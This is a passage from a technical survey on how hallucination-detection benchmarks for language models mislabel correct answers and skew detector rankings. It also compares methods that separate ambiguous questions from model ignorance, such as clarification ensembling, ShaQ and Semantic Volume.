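The simplest method, string match, accepts an answer only if its text matches the reference, apart from details such as capital letters. If the reference for the capital of France is "Paris", string match would accept "Paris" but reject "The capital of France is Paris".

Word overlap is more lenient. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, comes from research on summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If that series has $k$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $m$, the score is

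$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2k}{n + m}$$

Under one common rule, an answer counts as a hallucination if its score for word overlap with the reference is below 0.3. "The capital of France is Paris" shares one word with the reference "Paris", so it scores 2/7, or 0.29, and fails. Any answer longer than five words fails against a one-word reference, even if it is correct. A false answer can pass if its wording resembles the reference. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answered "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". The answer scores 0.5 because one of its two words matches.

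Researchers also use different thresholds. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists detector papers that require a score above 0.3 and others that require one above 0.5. "23 episodes" would count as correct under the 0.3 threshold but as a hallucination under the 0.5 threshold.

A judging model, usually an LLM, can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. In their main test of semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer meant the same as the expected one, without separately checking whether it was true. Human annotators can look up whether an answer is correct when the reference does not settle it, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use them to check other grading methods.

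### How a right answer becomes a "hallucination"

Janiak and colleagues describe a question that asks for one element a topographic map shows. The reference answer was "relief" and the model answered "elevation". They treat the mismatch as a failure to recognise two terms for the same thing, which a judging model could fix. But the question has other correct answers, such as rivers and roads, and a judge that only compares meanings would reject "rivers" because it doesn't mean the same thing as "relief".

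Underspecified questions cause the same problem. If the reference answer to "When was that building built?" is 1931, the grader will reject "1930", even though that is the correct year for the Chrysler Building.

Reference answers also go out of date. An answer key written in 2023 would give 2018 as the year the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. They won again in February 2025, so a grader using the old key would now reject the right answer and accept the wrong one. A detector that correctly flagged "2018" would appear to have raised a false alarm.

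### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Of the right answers, 48 match the answer key and 12 are valid alternatives that the key omits. A detector gives low scores to the 48 matching answers and equally high scores to the 40 wrong answers and the 12 alternatives. The alternatives are likely to score this high when the model spreads its probability over several valid answers.

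With correct labels, a random wrong answer always outscores one of the 48 and outscores one of the 12 half the time. The 48 make up 80 percent of the right answers, so

$$AUROC = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$$

If the grader marks the 12 alternatives as wrong, every answer marked wrong scores higher than every answer marked right, and the AUROC rises to 1.00. The table shows the results at a threshold that separates the high scores from the low ones.

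| | Correct labels | 12 alternatives marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled wrong | 40 | 52 |
| Answers labelled right | 60 | 48 |
| Flagged answers that count as catches | 40 | 52 |
| Flagged answers that count as false alarms | 12 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The detector has not changed, but its 12 false alarms now count as catches.

Now suppose a better detector gives the 12 alternatives the same low scores as the other right answers. Its true AUROC is 1.00. With the faulty labels, 12 of the 52 "wrong" answers have scores typical of right ones, so its measured AUROC is (40 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) / 52, or 0.88. The faulty labels therefore reverse the ranking of the two detectors, because the better one's low scores for valid alternatives count as errors.

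Label errors can raise or lower a detector's score. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tested detectors on tasks where a model works from retrieved documents, reports that noisy labels hurt detection performance. The score rises in the worked example because the label errors fall on the same answers as the detector's mistakes.

### Two definitions under one label

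Some labelling errors arise because researchers have not settled what they mean by a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two definitions. Let $a$ be an answer made up of claims $c$, and $R$ the reference. A value of 1 means that the answer is a hallucination. Under **reference faithfulness**, every claim needs support from the reference:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \quad \text{if some } c \text{ in } a \text{ has no support in } R$$

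Under **factual correctness**, a claim can go beyond the reference as long as it is true:

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \quad \text{if some } c \text{ in } a \text{ contradicts } R \text{, or is specific, checkable and false}$$

The two definitions disagree about true details that the reference leaves out. Suppose the question asks for the capital of France and the reference is "Paris":

| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
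|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "Lyon" | Hallucination | Hallucination |

Grading an answer by its faithfulness to a reference suits summaries, but on general questions it penalises a model for adding true information. Valjakka and colleagues argue that detector papers in effect apply this standard when they grade by word overlap, as does the semantic entropy study when it uses GPT-4 to compare meanings.

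Studies also differ on whether refusals count as hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues do not count "I am not sure" as one, because it makes no false claim, but Janiak and colleagues do. In one of their tests, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions, and these refusals made up more than a quarter of the answers labelled as hallucinations.

### How far labelling methods disagree

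To compare the methods, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered every question. One annotator labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where the reference answer was not enough, and found 401 hallucinations. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271.

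The researchers then labelled the same answers automatically. They gave seven judging models one prompt that defined a hallucination as an answer unfaithful to the reference and another that defined it as a factually incorrect answer. The table shows the total errors across all 900 answers for three of the judges and three other methods, measured against the first annotator's labels.

| Labelling method | Correct answers marked as hallucinations (of 499) | Hallucinations marked as correct (of 401) |
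|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reference-faithfulness prompt | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reference-faithfulness prompt | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt | 54 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B, reference-faithfulness prompt | 216 | 108 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual-correctness prompt | 26 | 260 |
| NLI model: does the reference entail the answer? | 468 | 6 |
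| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore: similarity of word vectors | 146 | 123 |

The first prompt told the judge to reject any claim the reference did not support. GPT-5.4 followed this instruction and marked three quarters of the correct answers as hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected far fewer correct answers with the same prompt, so capable judges can interpret the same definition differently. Llama 3 8B made the opposite error with the second prompt and accepted most of the hallucinations.

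The second prompt was also longer and more structured, so the researchers tested the new definition and the added structure separately with GPT-5-mini. Changing only the definition in a short prompt cut the number of correct answers the model rejected from 266 to 60. Adding structure to the factual-correctness prompt made little further difference. When the researchers removed the extra detail from answers, the share of correct answers that a judge rejected under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9 to 23.2 percent.

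ROUGE-L tends to reject long correct answers, but most of its errors here were accepted hallucinations because the thresholds were so low. Valjakka and colleagues chose the thresholds that best matched the human labels. These were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 used in detector papers. A threshold low enough to accept long correct answers also accepts many false ones.

Agreement also fell as answers got longer. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Long answers contain more claims to check, so some of these disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes.

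A judge using the factual-correctness prompt can still mark a valid alternative answer as a hallucination. The prompt allows an answer to include more information than the reference, but treats it as a hallucination if its core names a different entity, value or fact. A judge that followed this rule would reject "scorpion" as a desert animal if the reference was "camel".

A third prompt included a rule that any confident, specific answer was a hallucination if the reference was something like "unknown" or "cannot be determined". This rule could work for some disputed facts, but only if whoever wrote the reference recorded the dispute. Overall, the third prompt did not consistently improve on the second.

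Janiak and colleagues measured the effect on detector rankings. Valjakka and colleagues did not, because they compared labelling methods rather than detectors.

### What happened to the rankings

Janiak and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled each answer once by ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.3, and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They then calculated each detector's AUROC against both sets of labels. These are the results on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no worked examples:

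| Detector | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| Effective rank: spread of the model's internal states | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| EigenScore: spread of internal states over several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
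| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Length-normalised entropy: average token uncertainty over several answers | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |

The best of these six detectors under word-overlap grading only measured the length of the answer. Semantic entropy ranked fifth for Mistral and fourth for Llama under that grading, but first for both models with the judge's labels.

Answer length predicted hallucination labels well because ROUGE-L penalises long answers. ROUGE-L marked only 7.8 percent of Mistral's answers as correct, compared with 39.0 percent for the judge, so about a third of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were correct by the judge's labels. Any detector whose score rises with length would predict those false labels well. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, while semantic entropy's was lower, at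 0.44 and 0.63. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times added no information but raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

Apart from answer length, the largest fall was for perplexity with Mistral. The paper's abstract gives it as 45.9 percent, which is the fall divided by the lower score. Divided by the starting score of 0.852, the fall is 31 percent. The starting score may also be misleading, because Mistral's perplexity tended to decrease with length, so it should have ranked long answers as safer. None of the AUROCs in the paper is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers may have reversed any score that ranked answers backwards. If they did, 0.852 would mean that *low* perplexity predicted a hallucination label.

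Changing the labels raised some results. On TriviaQA with Llama, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 and perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. The two kinds of label also gave closer results when the prompt included five examples of short answers. With those examples, perplexity's score for Llama averaged 0.78 over the three question sets under either kind of label. Much of the distortion therefore came from comparing full sentences with one- or two-word references.

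The judge's labels had errors too. Janiak and colleagues checked 200 of Mistral's answers by hand, deliberately including cases where the two methods conflicted. People agreed with 74 percent of the judge's hallucination labels and 40 percent of ROUGE-L's. Both figures would probably be higher on a random sample. The judge also compared answers only with the reference answers, and many NQ-Open questions are underspecified or have correct answers missing from the key. Its labels corrected many errors over wording and length, but probably kept most of the errors in which a valid alternative was marked wrong.

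### Leaving the difficult questions out

Test builders can avoid these errors by choosing questions that have only one answer. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, requires that answer to be indisputable, which excludes questions about desert animals, unnamed buildings and the ownership of disputed islands.

In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) generated the PsiloQA dataset and then filtered out difficult questions. GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Other models answered without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o marked the words in each answer that conflicted with the reference or the passage. Another model then removed subjective questions, incomplete questions and refusals to answer. Together with checks for faulty markings, these filters removed 6,575 samples and left about 70,000.

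Rykov and colleagues explain that subjective questions are not factual, so it is hard to find inconsistencies by comparing the answers with a passage. Incomplete questions, such as "When was that building built?", refer to the missing passage or contain a pronoun with nothing to refer to. A question that looks complete but has two readings could pass this test, as could a clear question with several right answers. If the passage gave only one of those answers, GPT-4o might mark another as a hallucination.

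A manual check of 100 English samples would not necessarily reveal this. Three annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o about which words to mark, but they worked from the same general instructions. Valjakka and colleagues warn that agreement among people who judge answers by their faithfulness to a reference does not show that the labels measure factual correctness.

The argument for excluding such questions is that people and judging models can usually agree on whether a reply is right when a question has one short, undisputed answer. A low AUROC then points to a weakness in the detector rather than in the answer key, and researchers can compare detectors without first deciding what counts as a good answer to an opinion question.

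A test that leaves out certain questions provides no evidence about how detectors perform on them. In the worked example, suppose the 12 valid alternatives all came from multi-answer questions and the test builder removed those questions. The remaining 40 wrong and 48 right answers would give both detectors an AUROC of 1.00. That figure is accurate for clear questions, unlike the 1.00 produced by faulty labels. But the test could no longer show which detector raises false alarms on valid alternatives, and users who asked the excluded questions would still get those false alarms.

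## Methods that try to tell ambiguity from ignorance

A detector could raise fewer false alarms on questions with several right answers if its score showed why a model's answers vary. The impossibility result rules out finding the reason from the answer probabilities alone. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence by rewording the question, showing the model one of its own answers, or having a second model read the sampled answers.

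### Clarifying the question before answering it

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, propose a method with three steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one of them adds that the country is the US.
2. The model under test answers each clarified question ten times, and an LLM groups the answers by meaning.
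3. The method averages the answer distributions over the clarifications and splits the entropy of the average into two parts.

If $x$ is the question, $C$ a clarification and $Y$ an answer, the split is

$$H(Y \mid x) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid x)}_{\text{between clarifications}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\left[H(Y \mid x, C)\right]}_{\text{within clarifications}}$$

If answers differ between clarifications of a question, that counts as a sign that the question is unclear, while differences among answers to the same clarification count as a sign of ignorance, because the meaning is already fixed. The formula is the same as for an ensemble of models, but there disagreement between the members counts as ignorance.

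The table applies the split to three questions, each with a total entropy of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

| Question | Model's answers | Between | Within |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was that building completed? | Always 1930 for the Chrysler Building, always 1931 for the Empire State Building | 0.69 | 0 |
| When was the Chrysler Building completed? | 1930 half the time, 1929 half the time | 0 | 0.69 |
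| Name an animal that lives in the desert | "Camel" half the time, "scorpion" half the time | 0 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy would be the same for all three. The split distinguishes the unclear question from the guess about the Chrysler Building, so a system could ask which building the user means in the first case and look up the date in the second.

The desert question gets the same result as the guess, although both its answers are correct. It needs no clarification, so all of its entropy falls within clarifications. To count that entropy as ignorance, Hou and colleagues have to assume that unclear input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, which is false for questions with several correct answers. The model writing the clarifications might also narrow the question, for example by adding that the animal has a hump. The entropy would then fall between clarifications, and the system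 would ask the user for clarification it doesn't need.

Hou and colleagues tested whether disagreement between a model's answers to different clarifications of a question could identify the questions labelled ambiguous in AmbigQA. With GPT-3.5 Turbo answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. It rose to 0.898 when they replaced GPT-4's clarifications with the annotators' rewritten questions, which suggests that the generated clarifications limited performance. But the annotators wrote several versions only for questions they considered ambiguous, so their rewrites partly reveal the label.

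The researchers used total entropy to detect errors. Its AUROC was 0.723 on Natural Questions and 0.897 on school mathematics problems, compared with 0.638 and 0.882 for semantic entropy. These results do not show whether the entropy within clarifications would find errors on unclear questions with fewer false alarms, which is the main reason to separate it from the total.

### Replacing groups with degrees of similarity

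Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keep the clarifications but do not sort the answers into groups. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and a formula gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. The method divides the table of similarities by the number of answers and computes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The entropy is

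$$H_{VN} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

This measure is the von Neumann entropy, which the study at BNY also tested, but without clarifications. The entropy of the answers within each clarification, averaged across clarifications, measures ignorance. Subtracting this average from the entropy of all the answers together leaves the entropy due to an unclear question.

For example, "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could ask for a team or a player. Suppose a model always gives the same team for one reading and the same player for the other. If the two answers have similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 0.69 when $s$ is 0 and 0.20 when $s$ is 0.9. The method could therefore underestimate ambiguity when the answers have similar vectors, as the years 1930 and 1931 might.

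On AmbigInst, a set of instructions that Hou and colleagues deliberately made unclear, the part of the uncertainty due to ambiguity had an AUROC of 0.864 with the model Phi-4, compared with 0.717 for input clarification ensembling. The advantage was smaller on AmbigQA, where the ambiguity is subtler.

Walha and colleagues also used total entropy to detect errors. With Phi-4 on TriviaQA, the spectral method scored 0.919, clarification ensembling 0.895 and semantic entropy 0.847. On Natural Questions, both clarification methods scored about 0.82 and semantic entropy 0.762. The clarification methods used up to 100 answers per question and semantic entropy only ten, so the extra samples may explain some of the gain.

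### Finding the unclear phrase

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) presents ShaQ, a method that estimates how much each phrase in the input contributes to the uncertainty. One LLM marks ambiguous phrases, and another writes three interpretations of each. The answering model then gives five answers for every combination of interpretations.

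To divide the uncertainty among the phrases, ShaQ uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. The share of phrase $k$ is the average amount of entropy that clarifying it removes, over all the orders in which one could clarify the $n$ phrases:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{A} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\; I(Y; C_k \mid x, C_A)$$

Here $A$ runs over the sets of other phrases that could already be clear. The shares add up to Hou and colleagues' measure of disagreement between clarifications.

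Suppose a user asks "When did the film open there?" "Open" could mean the premiere or the general release, and "there" could mean London or New York. The premiere was on 1 May in London and 3 May in New York, and the general release was on 8 May in both. If the four combinations are equally likely and the model has every date right, the entropy of the answer is 1.04 nats. Clarifying "open" removes 0.69 of this and clarifying "there" removes 0.35, in either order. A system that could ask only one question should therefore ask about "open".

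ShaQ interprets each phrase separately, so it can produce combinations that make no sense. In "The man in the suit walked into the bank", for example, it could interpret the man as a bank robber and the bank as a riverbank. Lee and colleagues suggest that future work filter out such combinations.

As an ambiguity classifier, ShaQ had an AUROC of 0.777 with GPT-5.4 mini on 150 sentence pairs from AmbiEnt, while clarification ensembling had 0.554. The task in AmbiEnt is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows results from the three clarification studies on AmbigQA.

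| Study | Answering model | Semantic entropy | Clarification ensembling | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.549 | 0.717 | |
| Walha and colleagues | Phi-4 | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.692 (spectral) |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.595 | 0.604 (spectral) |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.572 | 0.607 | 0.658 (ShaQ) |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | | 0.646 | 0.636 (ShaQ) |
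| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | | 0.634 | 0.642 (ShaQ) |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | | 0.617 | 0.648 (ShaQ) |

Clarification helps, but the results are modest, and the original study still has the highest figure. Its setup may have been more favourable, because the researchers gave GPT-4 the 16 most similar questions they could find as examples, while Lee and colleagues used three fixed examples. Each study sampled only about 200 questions, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance.

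Knowing which phrase is unclear should make it easier to repair the question. To test this, Lee and colleagues had an LLM play a user who rewrites an ambiguous question after receiving feedback. With ShaQ's feedback, the rewrites changed 5.5 words on average and lowered the entropy of the answers by 0.039. With only a semantic entropy score as feedback, they changed 6.5 words and lowered the entropy by 0.033. The gain is small given that ShaQ needs 45 answers for a question with two unclear phrases and 135 for one with three.

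### Measuring the spread of paraphrases

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, look for ambiguity without answering the question at all. An LLM writes 20 expanded or reworded versions of it, and an embedding model turns each version into a vector of length 1. If the question is clear, the versions should mean nearly the same thing and their vectors should point in similar directions. The score is the logarithm of the squared volume that the vectors span:

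$$SV = \log\det\left(V^\top V + \epsilon I\right)$$

The columns of $V$ are the vectors, reduced to fewer dimensions, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when two versions are identical. For two vectors with similarity $s$, the determinant is about $1 - s^2$, so the score is −2.33 when $s$ is 0.95 and −0.45 when $s$ is 0.6.

Semantic Volume correctly classified 58.0 percent of the queries in CLAMBER, a set of about 3,000, half of them labelled ambiguous. Li and colleagues emphasise its F1 score of 69.0, which combines the share of ambiguous queries that the method flags with the share of its flags that are correct. But a method that flagged every query as ambiguous would score 66.7 on this set. Together, the two reported figures imply that Semantic Volume flagged about 93 percent of the ambiguous queries and 77 percent of the clear ones, so a system that relied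 on it would ask for clarification of most clear queries.

The same formula can detect errors by measuring the spread of 20 sampled answers. The published version of *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this detector outperformed the other methods on TriviaQA and SQuAD. The researchers labelled errors by word overlap with the reference, using the 0.3 threshold, and checked 1,000 labels by hand. They also added AmbigQA to the ambiguity test and found it harder than CLAMBER.

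Used together, the two scores would probably misclassify the desert question as a clear question that the model cannot answer, because its paraphrases should be similar while its answers vary.

### Showing the model an earlier answer

Iterative prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses the case that clarification misses. It shows the model one of its earlier answers and asks the question again. The reasoning is the same as with a model trained on pairs of answers. If a model has learned that a fire needs both heat and fuel, being shown "heat" should not change how often it gives each answer. A model that is guessing between two dates should shift towards the one it was shown.

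The mutual information between the earlier answer $Y_1$ and the new answer $Y_2$ measures the shift:

$$I(Y_1; Y_2) = \sum_{y_1, y_2} q(y_1, y_2) \log \frac{q(y_1, y_2)}{q(y_1)\,q(y_2)}$$

The score is zero if the new answer does not depend on the earlier one, and $\log 2$ if the model is evenly split between two answers and always repeats the earlier one.

Tomov and colleagues found a concordance of only 0.53 to 0.60 for this method on MAQA*, where 0.5 is chance. A likely cause is that models also react to a changed prompt for reasons other than ignorance. A model may copy whatever answer the prompt contains, or it may avoid that answer, replying "fuel" because the user already has "heat". If it always switches, the mutual information is again $\log 2$, even though both of its answers are correct. Tomov and colleagues' impossibility proof does not explain the low concordance, because it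 does not apply to a method that uses the model's reaction to a changed prompt.

The standard of comparison probably also lowered the result, because a model that always answers "oxygen" has a mutual information of zero but high epistemic uncertainty by that standard.

Iterative prompting may also misclassify underspecified questions. If the prompt gives 1930 as an answer to "When was that building completed?", the model could infer that the user means the Chrysler Building and change its answer to 1930. The method would treat that change as a sign of ignorance.

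### Having a second model read the answers

Most of these methods reduce the sampled answers to groups or vectors, which discards any explanations they contain. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), Nan, He and colleagues instead give the full text of the answers to a second model. One of their questions is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers were Robert Borden, with a note that he served until July, and others were Arthur Meighen, with a note that he took office in July. The explanations show that the answers differ over what "in 1920" means.

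The method samples ten answers and continues only if their entropy exceeds 0.89. If entropy is measured in bits, a 6–4 split is just above this threshold and a 7–3 split is just below it. The second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, then attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both. If it finds a gap, it also names the missing fact. For a question about how a torch works, it concluded that some answers left out the fact that a battery stores chemical energy.

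Nan and colleagues tested the diagnoses by rewriting each question more clearly and measuring how far the entropy fell. They did not test against AmbigQA's labels, which they consider subjective. Entropy fell greatly for questions diagnosed as ambiguous and changed little for those diagnosed as knowledge gaps. This supports the diagnoses, but a rewritten question can also contain hints that make it easier to answer. They chose Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the answering models because their answers varied a great deal. Many newer models rarely vary their answers, so fewer questions would reach the second model if they were used instead.

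None of the three labels fits the desert question, where the wording is clear and every answer is right. A well-informed second model could recognise such cases if the prompt included a label for them. But it would then rely on its own knowledge of deserts, so the method would become a form of fact-checking.

### Asking the model directly

The simplest approach is to ask the model whether the question is ambiguous. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, tried this on three question sets, giving the model a relevant passage with each question. Llama 2 70B was right 54 percent of the time on questions about financial documents and 47 percent on questions about stories, which is roughly chance. Asking it to reason step by step did not consistently help. Li and colleagues list CLAMBER results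 for five models, which were right between 46 and 57 percent of the time, depending on the model and prompt.

Newer models have not clearly done better. Lee and colleagues asked models how confident they were that an input was ambiguous. On AmbiEnt, the AUROC was 0.508 for GPT-5.4 mini, 0.455 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.429 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are small models, so the companies' larger ones might do better.

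Shi and colleagues had more success by asking the model to list every plausible answer. They repeated this several times and counted how often each answer appeared. If "1930" and "1931" both appear in all ten lists, the model probably sees two valid answers. If each appears in only five, the model may be guessing. They used variations on six labelled examples to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to interpret these counts. With Llama 2 70B, the classifier was right 65 percent of the time on ASQA, which derives from AmbigQA, 62 percent on the financial questions and 71 percent on the stories.

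Most of the remaining mistakes on ASQA were clear questions that the classifier labeled ambiguous. They made up about 25 percent of all the questions, compared with 32 percent when the researchers only applied a threshold to the entropy. The classifier would probably make the same mistake with the desert question, because "camel" and "scorpion" could both appear in nearly every list. Users would then have to clarify their question unnecessarily.

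A model's stated confidence in an answer can also be used to detect errors. On Natural Questions, Nan and colleagues found that stated confidence worked less well than comparing samples, with an AUROC of 0.641 against 0.693 for GPT-4o and 0.613 against 0.745 for Llama 3 8B. Hou and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where stated confidence scored 0.704 and semantic entropy 0.638. In the study of matched question triplets, stated confidence was also the best score for GPT-4.1 on single-answer questions, but it was much weaker on the other kinds. Like any single score, stated confidence doesn't show which response a question needs.

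### From diagnosis to response

The table compares what each method could distinguish in principle with what it costs and how researchers tested it.

| Method | What it could distinguish | Model calls for one question | Tested as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input clarification ensembling | Unclear question from ignorance | Ten answers per clarification, plus calls to clarify and group | Ambiguity classifier; error detector using total entropy |
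| Spectral decomposition | Unclear question from ignorance | Up to 100 answers, plus one call to clarify | Ambiguity classifier; error detector using total entropy |
| ShaQ | Unclear question from ignorance, and which phrase is unclear | 45 answers for two phrases, plus calls to find, interpret and group | Ambiguity classifier |
| Semantic Volume | Unclear question from clear question | 20 paraphrases, or 20 answers for error detection | Ambiguity classifier; error detector, with separate scores |
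| Iterative prompting | Several right answers from ignorance | One set of answers, plus another for each earlier answer shown | Detector of epistemic uncertainty on MAQA* |
| Diagnosis by a second model | Unclear question from ignorance | Ten answers, plus one or two calls | Diagnosis, checked by clarifying the question |
| Random forest on listed answers | Several plausible answers from guessing | Several lists | Ambiguity classifier |
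| Asking whether the question is ambiguous | Unclear question from clear question | One | Ambiguity classifier |

Some of these methods also help the system act on the diagnosis. If the question seems unclear, the system can offer the user the possible readings that clarification methods have already written, and ShaQ can pick out the phrase to ask about. If the model seems to lack knowledge, the system could use the missing fact that a second model names as a search query.

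Iterative prompting is the only one of these methods designed to recognise when a question has several right answers, and its results were poor. The others would tend to make the system abstain or ask for clarification when it could answer. Consistent errors also remain a problem, because when the system repeats the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to diagnose.

None of the methods has a category for contested questions. For example, a model asked which country owns the disputed island of Loaita Cay might divide its answers among China, Vietnam and the Philippines. If the clarifier finds nothing unclear in the question, clarification ensembling attributes the spread to ignorance. The clarifier might instead write one version of the question for each government's position. If the model answers each version consistently, the disagreement between clarifications is $\log 3$, or 1.10,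 and the system treats the question as unclear. It would then ask the user whose position to report, when it should explain that several governments claim the island.

Opinion questions raise a similar problem. Defining "compulsory" might make "Should voting be compulsory?" more precise, but people would still disagree about the answer. The second model's labels could include "informed people disagree", and it might identify a dispute from the explanations in the sampled answers. But if all ten answers named Vietnam, their entropy would be zero and the second model would never receive them.
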